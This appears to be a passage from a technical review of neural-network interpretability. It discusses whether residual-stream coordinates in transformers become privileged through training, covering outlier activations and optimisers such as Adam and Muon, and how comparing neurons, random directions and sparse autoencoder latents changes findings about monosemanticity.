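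Another approach treats pieces of the weights as the units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. For dense models, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that learns a set of components, each a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The components have to add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training writes them there. A component can combine weights from several neurons or include only some of one neuron's weights. The original method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its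 settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical but demonstrated it only on slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops a later version that still requires the components to add up to the network's weights.

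## Whether residual stream coordinates acquire meaning in training

The main objection to the broad definition is that a transformer's architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. But training could still make some coordinates different from the rest. Those coordinates would then be more than an accident of how the computer stores the vector, which would make the broad definition somewhat easier to defend.

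### Coordinates that stand out

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found two coordinates in BERT base, 308 and 381, with abnormally large values for most tokens. To disable a coordinate, they set its LayerNorm gain and constant term to zero in all 12 blocks. Disabling both coordinates changed only 48 weights but raised the model's loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of other coordinates raised it to 2.31 on average. GPT-2 was less fragile, and disabling the most damaging coordinate in a version with 770 million parameters raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2.

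The GPT-2 result is smaller but more relevant here, because BERT's architecture already distinguishes the residual axes. BERT applies LayerNorm to the residual stream after adding each layer's output, so the LayerNorm gains scale each coordinate of the stream separately and can't be folded into the next matrix. GPT-2 and Llama normalise only the copy that each layer reads, so their architecture explains unusual coordinates less easily.

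Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied how a few dominant coordinates distort the cosine similarity between activation vectors. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed about 97% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero. Yet zeroing the dominant coordinates hardly changed either model's predictions.

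This seems to conflict with *BERT Busters*, where disabling two coordinates raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4. But Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time and tested only the last four, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates throughout the model. When they disabled BERT's outliers in the last block alone, the model still performed well. A coordinate can apparently matter in the middle of a network but have little use near the end.

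*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a few values are thousands of times larger than the median. These values occur in fixed coordinates but only at certain tokens. The table gives two Llama models' average accuracy on five benchmarks before and after an intervention at the layer where the massive activations first appear.

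| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Tokens | the first token, and the first full stop or line break | the first token |
| Largest value | 2,622 | 1,264 |
| Median value | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy, unchanged model | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Accuracy, massive activations set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Accuracy, massive activations set to their averages | 68.94% | 71.92% |

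In LLaMA2-7B, the intervention changed at most four numbers in a text. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

Massive activations differ in more than size from the outliers in BERT, which appear at most tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten persistently large coordinates, but they don't include 1415 and 2533, where its massive activations occur. The distinction is less clear in some newer models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has persistent outliers but no massive activations.

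### The kurtosis test

Counting outliers requires a threshold, such as "any value above 6". In their 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure without one and chose kurtosis, which is large when a few extreme values account for most of the variation in a list. For a vector with entries x_i and average μ,

kurtosis = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x_i − μ)²]²

Suppose a vector has 768 entries, one equal to 50 and the rest equal to 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. The average is close to zero, so the kurtosis is about the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. The mean fourth power is (50⁴ + 767)/768, or about 8,139, and the mean square is (50² + 767)/768, or about 4.25. This gives a kurtosis of about 450.

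A random rotation spreads the vector's length over all 768 coordinates. A typical entry then has a size of about 2, and the largest is usually around 7. The entries look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

Elhage and colleagues argue that any model without special residual axes should give a kurtosis of about 3. If each feature points in a random direction, its entries resemble draws from a normal distribution, and adding several such features produces another normal distribution. An average kurtosis well above 3, measured over many tokens, is therefore evidence that the residual axes are special, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't.

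However, a high kurtosis can come from a single special axis, so it is little evidence about the others. In the example, if we rotated the other 767 coordinates among themselves and left the coordinate whose value is 50 unchanged, the kurtosis would still be about 450. The test can also miss meaningful axes. If every coordinate represented a separate yes-or-no property as 1 or −1, with about as many of each, the kurtosis would be only 1.

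### Testing the possible causes

Elhage and colleagues ran the test on a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at some point in the test data. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the extreme activations, because its mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. But a model trained with a form of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

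Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one can lose digits of the small one. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating a finished model had almost no effect on its predictions, but rounding might still matter during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

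- In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back.
- In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had a different rotation.

Both models learned about as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. Transformers can evidently train well without special axes in the residual stream.

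The shared rotation also meant that the computer stored the stream in different axes from those the layers used for their calculations. Along the layers' axes, the activations were as extreme as in the original model. With independent rotations, the layers had no common axes, and the activations were only slightly more extreme than a bell curve would produce. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and seem to need many layers sharing those axes.

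This suggested that the cause was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues had used Adam, which treats each stored weight separately. They attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively, because some unidentified mechanism might also have contributed.

### How Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam instead changes weight i by

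−η m_i / (√v_i + ε)

where m_i is a running average of the weight's gradient, v_i is a running average of its square, η sets the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, m and √v are both (3, 4). Adam divides m by √v, so it moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (−1, −1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, which is a step in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) on the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas SGD would move along (−3, −4) in either case.

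*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's weights, trains it and then reverses the rotation. SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

This explains how Adam can favour the stored axes, but not why a few coordinates become so large. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *From Attention to Activation*. They noticed that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so the optimiser must have given those weights unusually large updates. They then trained a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with several optimisers. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

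| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, like Adam, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's gradients. OrthoAdam, Kaul and colleagues' own method, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, calculates Adam's step on the new axes and rotates the step back. It performs almost as well as Adam, so comparing the two gives better evidence than SGD alone could.

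But Adam is not the only cause. All five models in the table had two architectural changes: a single gain in each normalisation layer and a modified softmax. The ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, while the modified version lets them sum to less. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis rose to 381 when each coordinate had a separate gain, and to 323 when the model used the ordinary softmax.

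The result for gains is compatible with the earlier finding about LayerNorm, because either Adam or separate gains may be enough to produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can form without separate gains when the model is trained with Adam, and Kaul and colleagues showed that they can form with separate gains when it is trained with a different optimiser.

Softmax mostly affects the first token. With ordinary softmax, a head must attend to something even when no token is useful, and it often attends to the first token. In a longer run with ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced average kurtosis from 142 to 20 at later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. This suggests that massive activations and persistent outliers have partly different causes.

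### Why rotating a finished model removes its outliers

Outliers are a practical problem for quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values have to cover the range from −50 to 50, they are about 7 apart, and every entry of 1 or −1 in the earlier example rounds to zero. After a random rotation, the range is roughly −7 to 7, so the values are about 1 apart and rounding leaves most entries approximately unchanged.

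*QuaRot* and *SliceGPT* both rotate the residual stream in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* does this to run models with 4-bit numbers, and *SliceGPT* does it to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices.

This is consistent with the evidence that the axes are special, because the outcome of training depends on the axes even though the function the model computes does not. Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, each with its own residual axes. Adam tends to reach a set in which a few large directions lie along the stored axes. Rotating that set produces an equivalent one in which those directions lie between the axes.

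Rotation removes outliers from the list of coordinates without removing anything from the vector. In the example, most of the vector's length still lies along a single direction after rotation. Rotating LLaMA2-7B and then removing the direction that used to be coordinate 1415 at the affected tokens would do exactly as much damage as zeroing that coordinate in the original model. *S2D* (2026), a paper on quantisation, cites the disappearance of outliers under rotation as evidence that they are not functionally necessary. Supporting that conclusion would require models that never developed large directions, because a finished model keeps its large directions when rotated.

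### Training with Muon

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, can be used to train such models. It processes the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. The gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains a strength for each pair of directions. Muon replaces all the strengths with approximately 1, so its update is based on UVᵀ. If a rotation R is applied to the axes on one side of the matrix, G becomes RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ and the update becomes (RU)Vᵀ = R(UVᵀ), which is the old update rotated. Muon's updates therefore do not favour the stored axes.

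Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared Adam with their complete method for preventing outliers, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. They report that after training on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with the complete method. Average scores on ten benchmarks were almost the same, at 41.5 and 41.4 respectively. A model they then trained with the method on a trillion tokens also remained free of outliers.

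Muon alone did not prevent outliers. The complete method also used a single gain in each normalisation layer and added learned matrices next to the embeddings, which Park and colleagues still trained with Adam because it was faster. The other four Muon-trained versions had excess kurtosis between 67 and 1,575. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that separate gains can produce outliers without Adam. But the two studies disagree about attention. In Park and colleagues' model, heads still concentrated on particular tokens without massive activations.

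Switching optimisers after pretraining may have little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The differences were small: Muon gave lower kurtosis on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and effectively the same on two.

Several recent large models were trained with Muon from the start. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and used a variant called MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) also names DeepSeek-V4. These models may still have outliers, because developers usually train the embeddings with Adam, and Park and colleagues needed changes to the architecture as well. But the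 outliers of Adam-trained models may be a poor guide to newer models.

### Unusual coordinates and interpretable ones

Replacing massive activations with their averages left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that their exact values carry very little information about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, the constant terms that many networks add to their calculations. The coordinates still distinguish a few tokens, such as the first one, from the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel similarly found that the dominant coordinates in their models responded mainly to full stops and to the first position.

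Persistent outliers may carry even less information. Qiu and colleagues argue that they mainly control the size of the other coordinates. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them. If there are 768 coordinates and each is 1 or −1, the root mean square is 1. Changing one coordinate to 50 raises it to 2.06, so normalisation shrinks the others to about 0.48 in magnitude. The outlier itself becomes about 24, but the learned gains for such coordinates can be as low as 0.006, which would reduce it to about 0.15. The outlier would then affect the next layer almost entirely by shrinking the other coordinates.

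They tested this on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training fail. But in a model that already had gates in its attention layers, adding a learned gate after each RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. Training apparently depended on some way to rescale activations, which either outliers or a gate could provide. *Understanding and Minimising* (2024) reports that a redesigned block that omits the usual normalisation layers also reduces outliers, without slowing training or making it less stable.

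After fine-tuning, two of BERT's outlier coordinates look like specialised units, but neither is essential for learning the tasks it affects. Disabling coordinate 308 in the fine-tuned model lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity but only 2.2 on a test of grammatical acceptability. For coordinate 381, the losses were 4.4 and 22.2 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled either coordinate before fine-tuning, the model lost less than one point on each test. They also found that two published copies of BERT base have their outliers in different coordinates and with opposite signs, so even if an outlier had a consistent role, its coordinate number would not identify that role in another copy.

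*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example for the broad definition. It reports that a single coordinate of the input to one MLP layer controls whether massive activations appear. The coordinate's position is fixed within each model, and the massive activations appear when its value is high enough (or, in some models, low enough). One stored coordinate therefore has a specific causal role. But the explanation also involves the MLP's hidden units, because the massive activations come from a few columns of the down-projection matrix, and each column is the output vector of one hidden unit.

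Training can therefore give individual residual coordinates a distinctive size and even a distinctive function, which is a reason to examine them. But a coordinate that marks the first token or rescales the others does not detect something like plural nouns or Python code. Unusual values alone do not make a coordinate interpretable, and hundreds of other coordinates in the same vector have ordinary values.

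## How the unit changes findings about monosemanticity

Whether a coordinate responds to one feature or several depends on the choice of axes as well as the network. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one giving the strength of "this noun is plural" and the other the strength of "this text is Python code". Both are monosemantic. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate responds to both features, with weights of 0.71 or −0.71.

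| Text | Original coordinates | Coordinates after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A plural noun outside code | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Python code without a plural noun | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A plural noun in Python code | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Both new coordinates would look polysemantic when inspected individually, although there is no superposition and rotating the axes back separates the features exactly.

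Rotating the coordinates has a much stronger effect in wide layers. Suppose the features are independent and have equal variance. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation lowers the correlation between a feature and its own coordinate from 1 to 0.71. In 768 dimensions, a random rotation spreads every feature over all the coordinates, and a typical correlation has a magnitude of about 0.04. A layer with a dedicated unit for each of 768 features would seem to have no interpretable units after such a rotation.

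When two features share a coordinate of the MLP activations, that is a fact about the network, because the architecture fixes those axes. In the residual stream, the same observation may only reflect the basis in which the computer stores the vector. Nanda doesn't apply "polysemantic" to the residual stream, or to queries, keys and values, because "there's no privileged basis to be polysemantic in". However, he thinks a basis can be more or less privileged, partly because of the Adam optimizer.

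### Random directions as a control

A count of monosemantic units is hard to interpret without a count for other directions in the same space. The natural control is to test random directions the same way as the stored coordinates. If the random directions do equally well, the stored coordinates don't explain the result. Either meaningful directions are common throughout the space, or the test is too easy to pass.

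Researchers first ran this comparison on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that activated a unit most strongly, then drew a random direction and collected the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with it. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. One random direction, for instance, favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the stored axes are no better than random ones for inspecting a layer, but they judged the images by eye and reported no counts.

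In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with a measure that a computer could apply to every unit. They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. Their method has three steps.

1. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and mark the regions above that level.
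2. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the area that belongs to both by the area that belongs to either.
3. If the best concept scores above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 and the two overlap on 300, the score is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. The unit then counts as a lamp detector unless it scores higher for another concept. A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

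Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. When they randomly rotated the layer's activations, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. The rotation destroyed no information, because reversing it before the next layer would leave every classification unchanged.

The two studies tested directions differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for something in common among a few extreme images, which people can find in many sets of similar images. Bau and colleagues required a match with a named concept throughout a dataset, and a unit's score fell if it missed regions or marked the wrong ones. Their result is better evidence that the stored axes matter in a convolutional network, where every activation comes out of an elementwise nonlinearity. It doesn't show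 how many units are monosemantic, because 0.04 is a low threshold and one unit can exceed it for several concepts, of which Bau and colleagues kept only the best match.

### The control in BERT's residual stream

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) uses "neuron" in the broad sense. Its neurons are the 768 coordinates of BERT base's final hidden state at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. That state is the output of the last block, so none of these neurons is a hidden unit of an MLP.

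In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences with the highest values of coordinate 221 tended to be about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they tended to be about dated historical events, and in novels, about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear meaning for the coordinate, but the three meanings are unrelated.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, drawn from four datasets. They did not know whether a set contained top-ranked sentences or random ones.

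| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a stored coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were therefore real, but just as common along random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the dataset changes which sentences lie furthest along a direction.

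Some meanings carried over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often particular words occurred as a coordinate's value rose. The frequency rose or fell steadily for 27.0% of word-coordinate pairs in novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. Only about 5.9% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in both, roughly twice what one would expect if the two sets of trends were unrelated. Most trends still appeared in only one dataset.

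With 25 coordinates, the true rate of patterns could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for the stored axes. It does rule out a difference like the one in AlexNet. Someone who doesn't count residual stream coordinates as neurons would have predicted this result, and it does not show how MLP neurons would compare with random directions.

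### Matching MLP neurons across models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, rotated MLP activations taken after GELU. They tested whether neurons in one GPT-2 model had counterparts in four others of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four.

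A high correlation could arise without any special role for the stored axes, since a search over so many units will usually find something similar. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess = average over the other models of (best match − best match after rotation)

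If a neuron's best matches average 0.75, and its best matches after rotation average 0.15, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if the excess is above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same threshold and rotated baseline to follow five GPT-2 small models through training.

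Passing is strong evidence that the axes matter for those neurons, for the same reason it was for the LSTM coordinates that Dalvi and colleagues matched across models. The rotated baseline adds a control, because the rotated activations contain nearly the same information as the originals.

Many universal neurons also have simple descriptions. Some respond to one word. 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons respond to places in Canada or to tokens that come right after a token containing a comma.

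The other 98.7% of neurons are harder to interpret. Neurons in two models might have clear but different functions and so fail the universality test, which means 1.3% is not an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic. But the inputs to GELU suggest that most neurons are not clean detectors. For universal neurons, these inputs are usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a unit that detects something rare. For the rest, the typical distribution has a kurtosis of about 3, as a random mixture of many features would.

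Universal neurons need not be monosemantic either. Gurnee and colleagues found many that seemed to duplicate another neuron in the same model, although few had nearly identical weights. One of their explanations is that the duplicates respond to the same common features but to different rarer ones. They see the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a network does.

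### Comparing directions within one model

In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared sets of directions for reading the residual stream and the vectors that layers add to it. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens with the concept and 5,000 without it, matched for the token and its position where possible. Each direction served as a classifier, with a token classified as having the concept if the dot product of the direction and the hidden state was on one side of a threshold. A set's score is the accuracy of its best direction, and guessing gives 50%.

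The table shows the scores for "this token has occurred before", measured in the residual stream after four of the blocks.

| Set of directions | Block 1 | Block 6 | Block 9 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input directions of MLP neurons | 77% | 92% | 74% | 63% |
| Singular vectors of those input directions | 60% | 62% | 59% | 61% |
| Output directions of MLP neurons | 92% | 88% | 62% | 63% |
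| Stored coordinates | 63% | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Singular vectors of the hidden states | 61% | 62% | 59% | 61% |

(The thesis names GPT-2 medium as the model, but its results cover 12 blocks, the number in GPT-2 small.)

Singular vectors are perpendicular directions that summarise a matrix, so the singular vectors of the hidden states give an alternative set of axes for the residual stream. The stored coordinates did only slightly better than these axes, if at all. The neurons' input directions did much better than their own singular vectors in the first nine blocks, which suggests that the particular directions matter, not only the space they span. Kearney found that the input directions scored highest on the vast majority of concepts and takes this as support for the privileged basis argument.

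That support is weaker than it looks in the table. An MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and Kearney judged each set by its best member, so the larger sets had more chances of a high score. The thesis does not include an equally large set of random directions, which would have made it possible to measure this advantage. Set size cannot be the whole explanation, because there are as many output directions as input directions, and the output directions did worse in the later blocks. The gap was also small for some concepts. For "this is the third-to-last token in the sentence", the input directions scored 65% after the last block and the stored coordinates scored 61%.

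Kearney's scores also leave out GELU. They measure how easily one can read a concept from the residual stream along a neuron's input direction, so they don't show that the neuron's activation represents only that concept.

### Scoring explanations of neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that does not need a list of concepts. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how it works. GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A simulator, also GPT-4, uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

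OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is 48 blocks with 6,400 hidden units each, so the study used the narrow definition.

The average score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147. In the rotated example, a perfect simulator given an explanation that named only one feature would score 0.71 on a coordinate. The same simulator would score about 0.147 on a unit that mixed about 46 independent features of equal strength. The neurons may be less mixed than that, because poor explanations and poor simulation also lower the score.

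Bills and colleagues then searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to explain. Starting from random directions, they repeatedly wrote an explanation for the current direction and adjusted the direction to agree better with the simulator. The average score rose to 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

A fair test of the stored axes would compare neurons with random directions, not optimised ones. The search selected directions for their scores, while the neurons were whatever training had produced. The optimised directions might also cover the same few easy features repeatedly, whereas a layer's neurons together describe everything in its activations.

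The architecture can also change the result. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions improved their neurons' scores. A low average score in GPT-2 XL is therefore partly due to GPT-2's design.

### What sparse autoencoders were compared with

The best-known argument for SAEs is that their latents are more interpretable than neurons, but researchers have compared the latents with different things.

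*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares SAE latents from the residual stream with the stream's stored coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. The study scored 150 units of each kind using Bills and colleagues' method. SAE latents scored far higher overall, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA was comparable in layer 4, and in the final layer the latents were hardly better than the alternatives.

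The stored coordinates in this comparison are not neurons on the narrow definition, and outscoring them is not enough to justify using SAEs. In the rotated example, an SAE could recover the two original features and outscore both coordinates, even though the layer has no superposition and a rotation would work just as well.

ICA helps separate these possibilities. Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it can correct a bad choice of axes but cannot resolve superposition. Where ICA scores as well as the SAE, the scores provide no evidence that the SAE's extra latents made the units easier to interpret. The SAE might still represent more features in total, which an average score per unit does not measure.

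The treatment of negative values also matters. A latent's activation is never negative, so the study set all negative values of the stored coordinates and random directions to zero before scoring them. This makes the units look more alike, but it ignores whatever a coordinate's negative values represent.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents with a harder baseline, neurons in the narrow sense, by training an SAE on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a combination of neuron activations, and argue that these are better units of analysis than single neurons. This comparison bears directly on the narrow definition, but because the model has only one layer, it doesn't show how large the advantage would be in a deep one.

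Later work on automated descriptions has moved to larger models without settling on one basis for comparison. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) covers SAE latents, including some for Llama 3.1 8B, and explains only their nonzero activations. A gap between the two studies' scores would not measure the advantage of SAEs, because the studies differ in task as well as unit. Leaving out zeros gives a natural set of examples for latents, which are exactly zero on most tokens, but not for gated neurons, which are almost never exactly zero.

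A more recent score has the same limitation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. A language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which of a set of new text sequences will activate it:

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

Here M is the number of sequences, y_m is 1 if the latent activates in sequence m and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_m is the judge's prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions. For a neuron, someone must first choose how large an activation counts as activating, and a different cut-off can change the score even if the neuron stays the same. The mix of sequences also matters, because a judge that always gives the more common answer can score well. The SAEBench score is therefore not comparable with the correlations that Bills and colleagues report, even for the same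 unit.

The advantage of SAE features is least informative when they are compared with residual coordinates, because almost any method for choosing directions might beat those coordinates. It is more informative when they are compared with MLP neurons, provided both kinds of unit are evaluated with the same test on the same texts.

### Strong activations and weak ones

A test can examine only the texts that activate a unit most strongly, or it can cover the unit's whole range. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and showed the explainer the top 20. They then calculated two scores. The first used random texts, which represent the unit's ordinary behaviour but may contain few activations if the unit is rarely active. The second, the top-and-random score, also included texts with very high activations. The layer 10 averages of 0.147 and 0.718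 are both top-and-random scores.

Top activations are much more representative of some units' behavior than others'. Suppose one unit is active at a fixed strength on 0.1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. An explanation of its top 0.1% of activations covers all of its activity. If another unit's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, its top 0.1% account for only about 1% of its variance. The second unit's top examples could share a clear pattern even if the rest of its activity has no simple description.

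Random directions and many residual coordinates tend to resemble the second unit, whereas sparse neurons and SAE latents resemble the first. A test that uses only top activations therefore misses one of the main differences between the two groups. The studies with a random or rotated control fit this explanation.

| Study | Activation | Part of the range tested | Stored axes better than the control? |
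|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | late layers of image classifiers | a few top images | no visible difference |
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer | top 0.5% of locations, compared with every labelled region | yes, five times as many concepts |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | BERT's final hidden state | top ten sentences | no |
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP activations in GPT-2 | all activations | yes, for about 1–4% of neurons |

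In the table, the type of activation varies along with the part of the range, so we cannot separate their effects. BERT's hidden state might show no advantage for its stored axes even if the annotators had examined every sentence. A cleaner experiment would score the neurons of one MLP layer and random directions in the same layer, first on top activations and then on all activations. The post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* does part of this. It compares sparse coding with alternatives that include an MLP layer's neurons, and it reports separate scores for top texts, random texts and the two together.

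### How strict the standard is

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons against a much stricter standard. Their first test requires a neuron to activate on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. Their second requires that intervening on the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

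A neuron can fail the first test even when simulated activations correlate highly with its true ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on each of 100 tokens about Canada, 2 on each of 300 unrelated tokens, and zero on the rest of a 10,000-token sample. If the explanation mentions only Canada, and the simulator predicts 10 on those 100 tokens and zero elsewhere, the correlation is about 0.94. Three quarters of the tokens that activate the neuron have nothing to do with Canada. The neuron would probably still be monosemantic by Nanda's looser standard, but Huang and colleagues would count 300 errors.

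SAE latents can also fail a strict standard, though in a different way. The latent that Chanin and colleagues found for words beginning with "S" did not activate on "short". It would pass a lenient test, because its top activations would all be words that fit the description, but it would fail the "all" half of the first test because it misses words it should include. Since absorption is so common, a stricter standard could lower the scores of latents as well as neurons, and not necessarily by the same amount.

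Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold separates universal neurons from the rest. They used 0.5, and a lower threshold would have raised the share of neurons counted as universal above 1.3%. Comparisons between networks are less sensitive to the threshold than counts are. When Bau and colleagues varied their threshold of 0.04, the number of detectors changed in every network, but the networks stayed in the same order.

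## How the unit changes the size of circuits

Researchers can also compare units without judging what any of them means. They pick something a model does, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and count how many units they have to keep for the model to go on doing it. The units they keep and the connections among them form a circuit.

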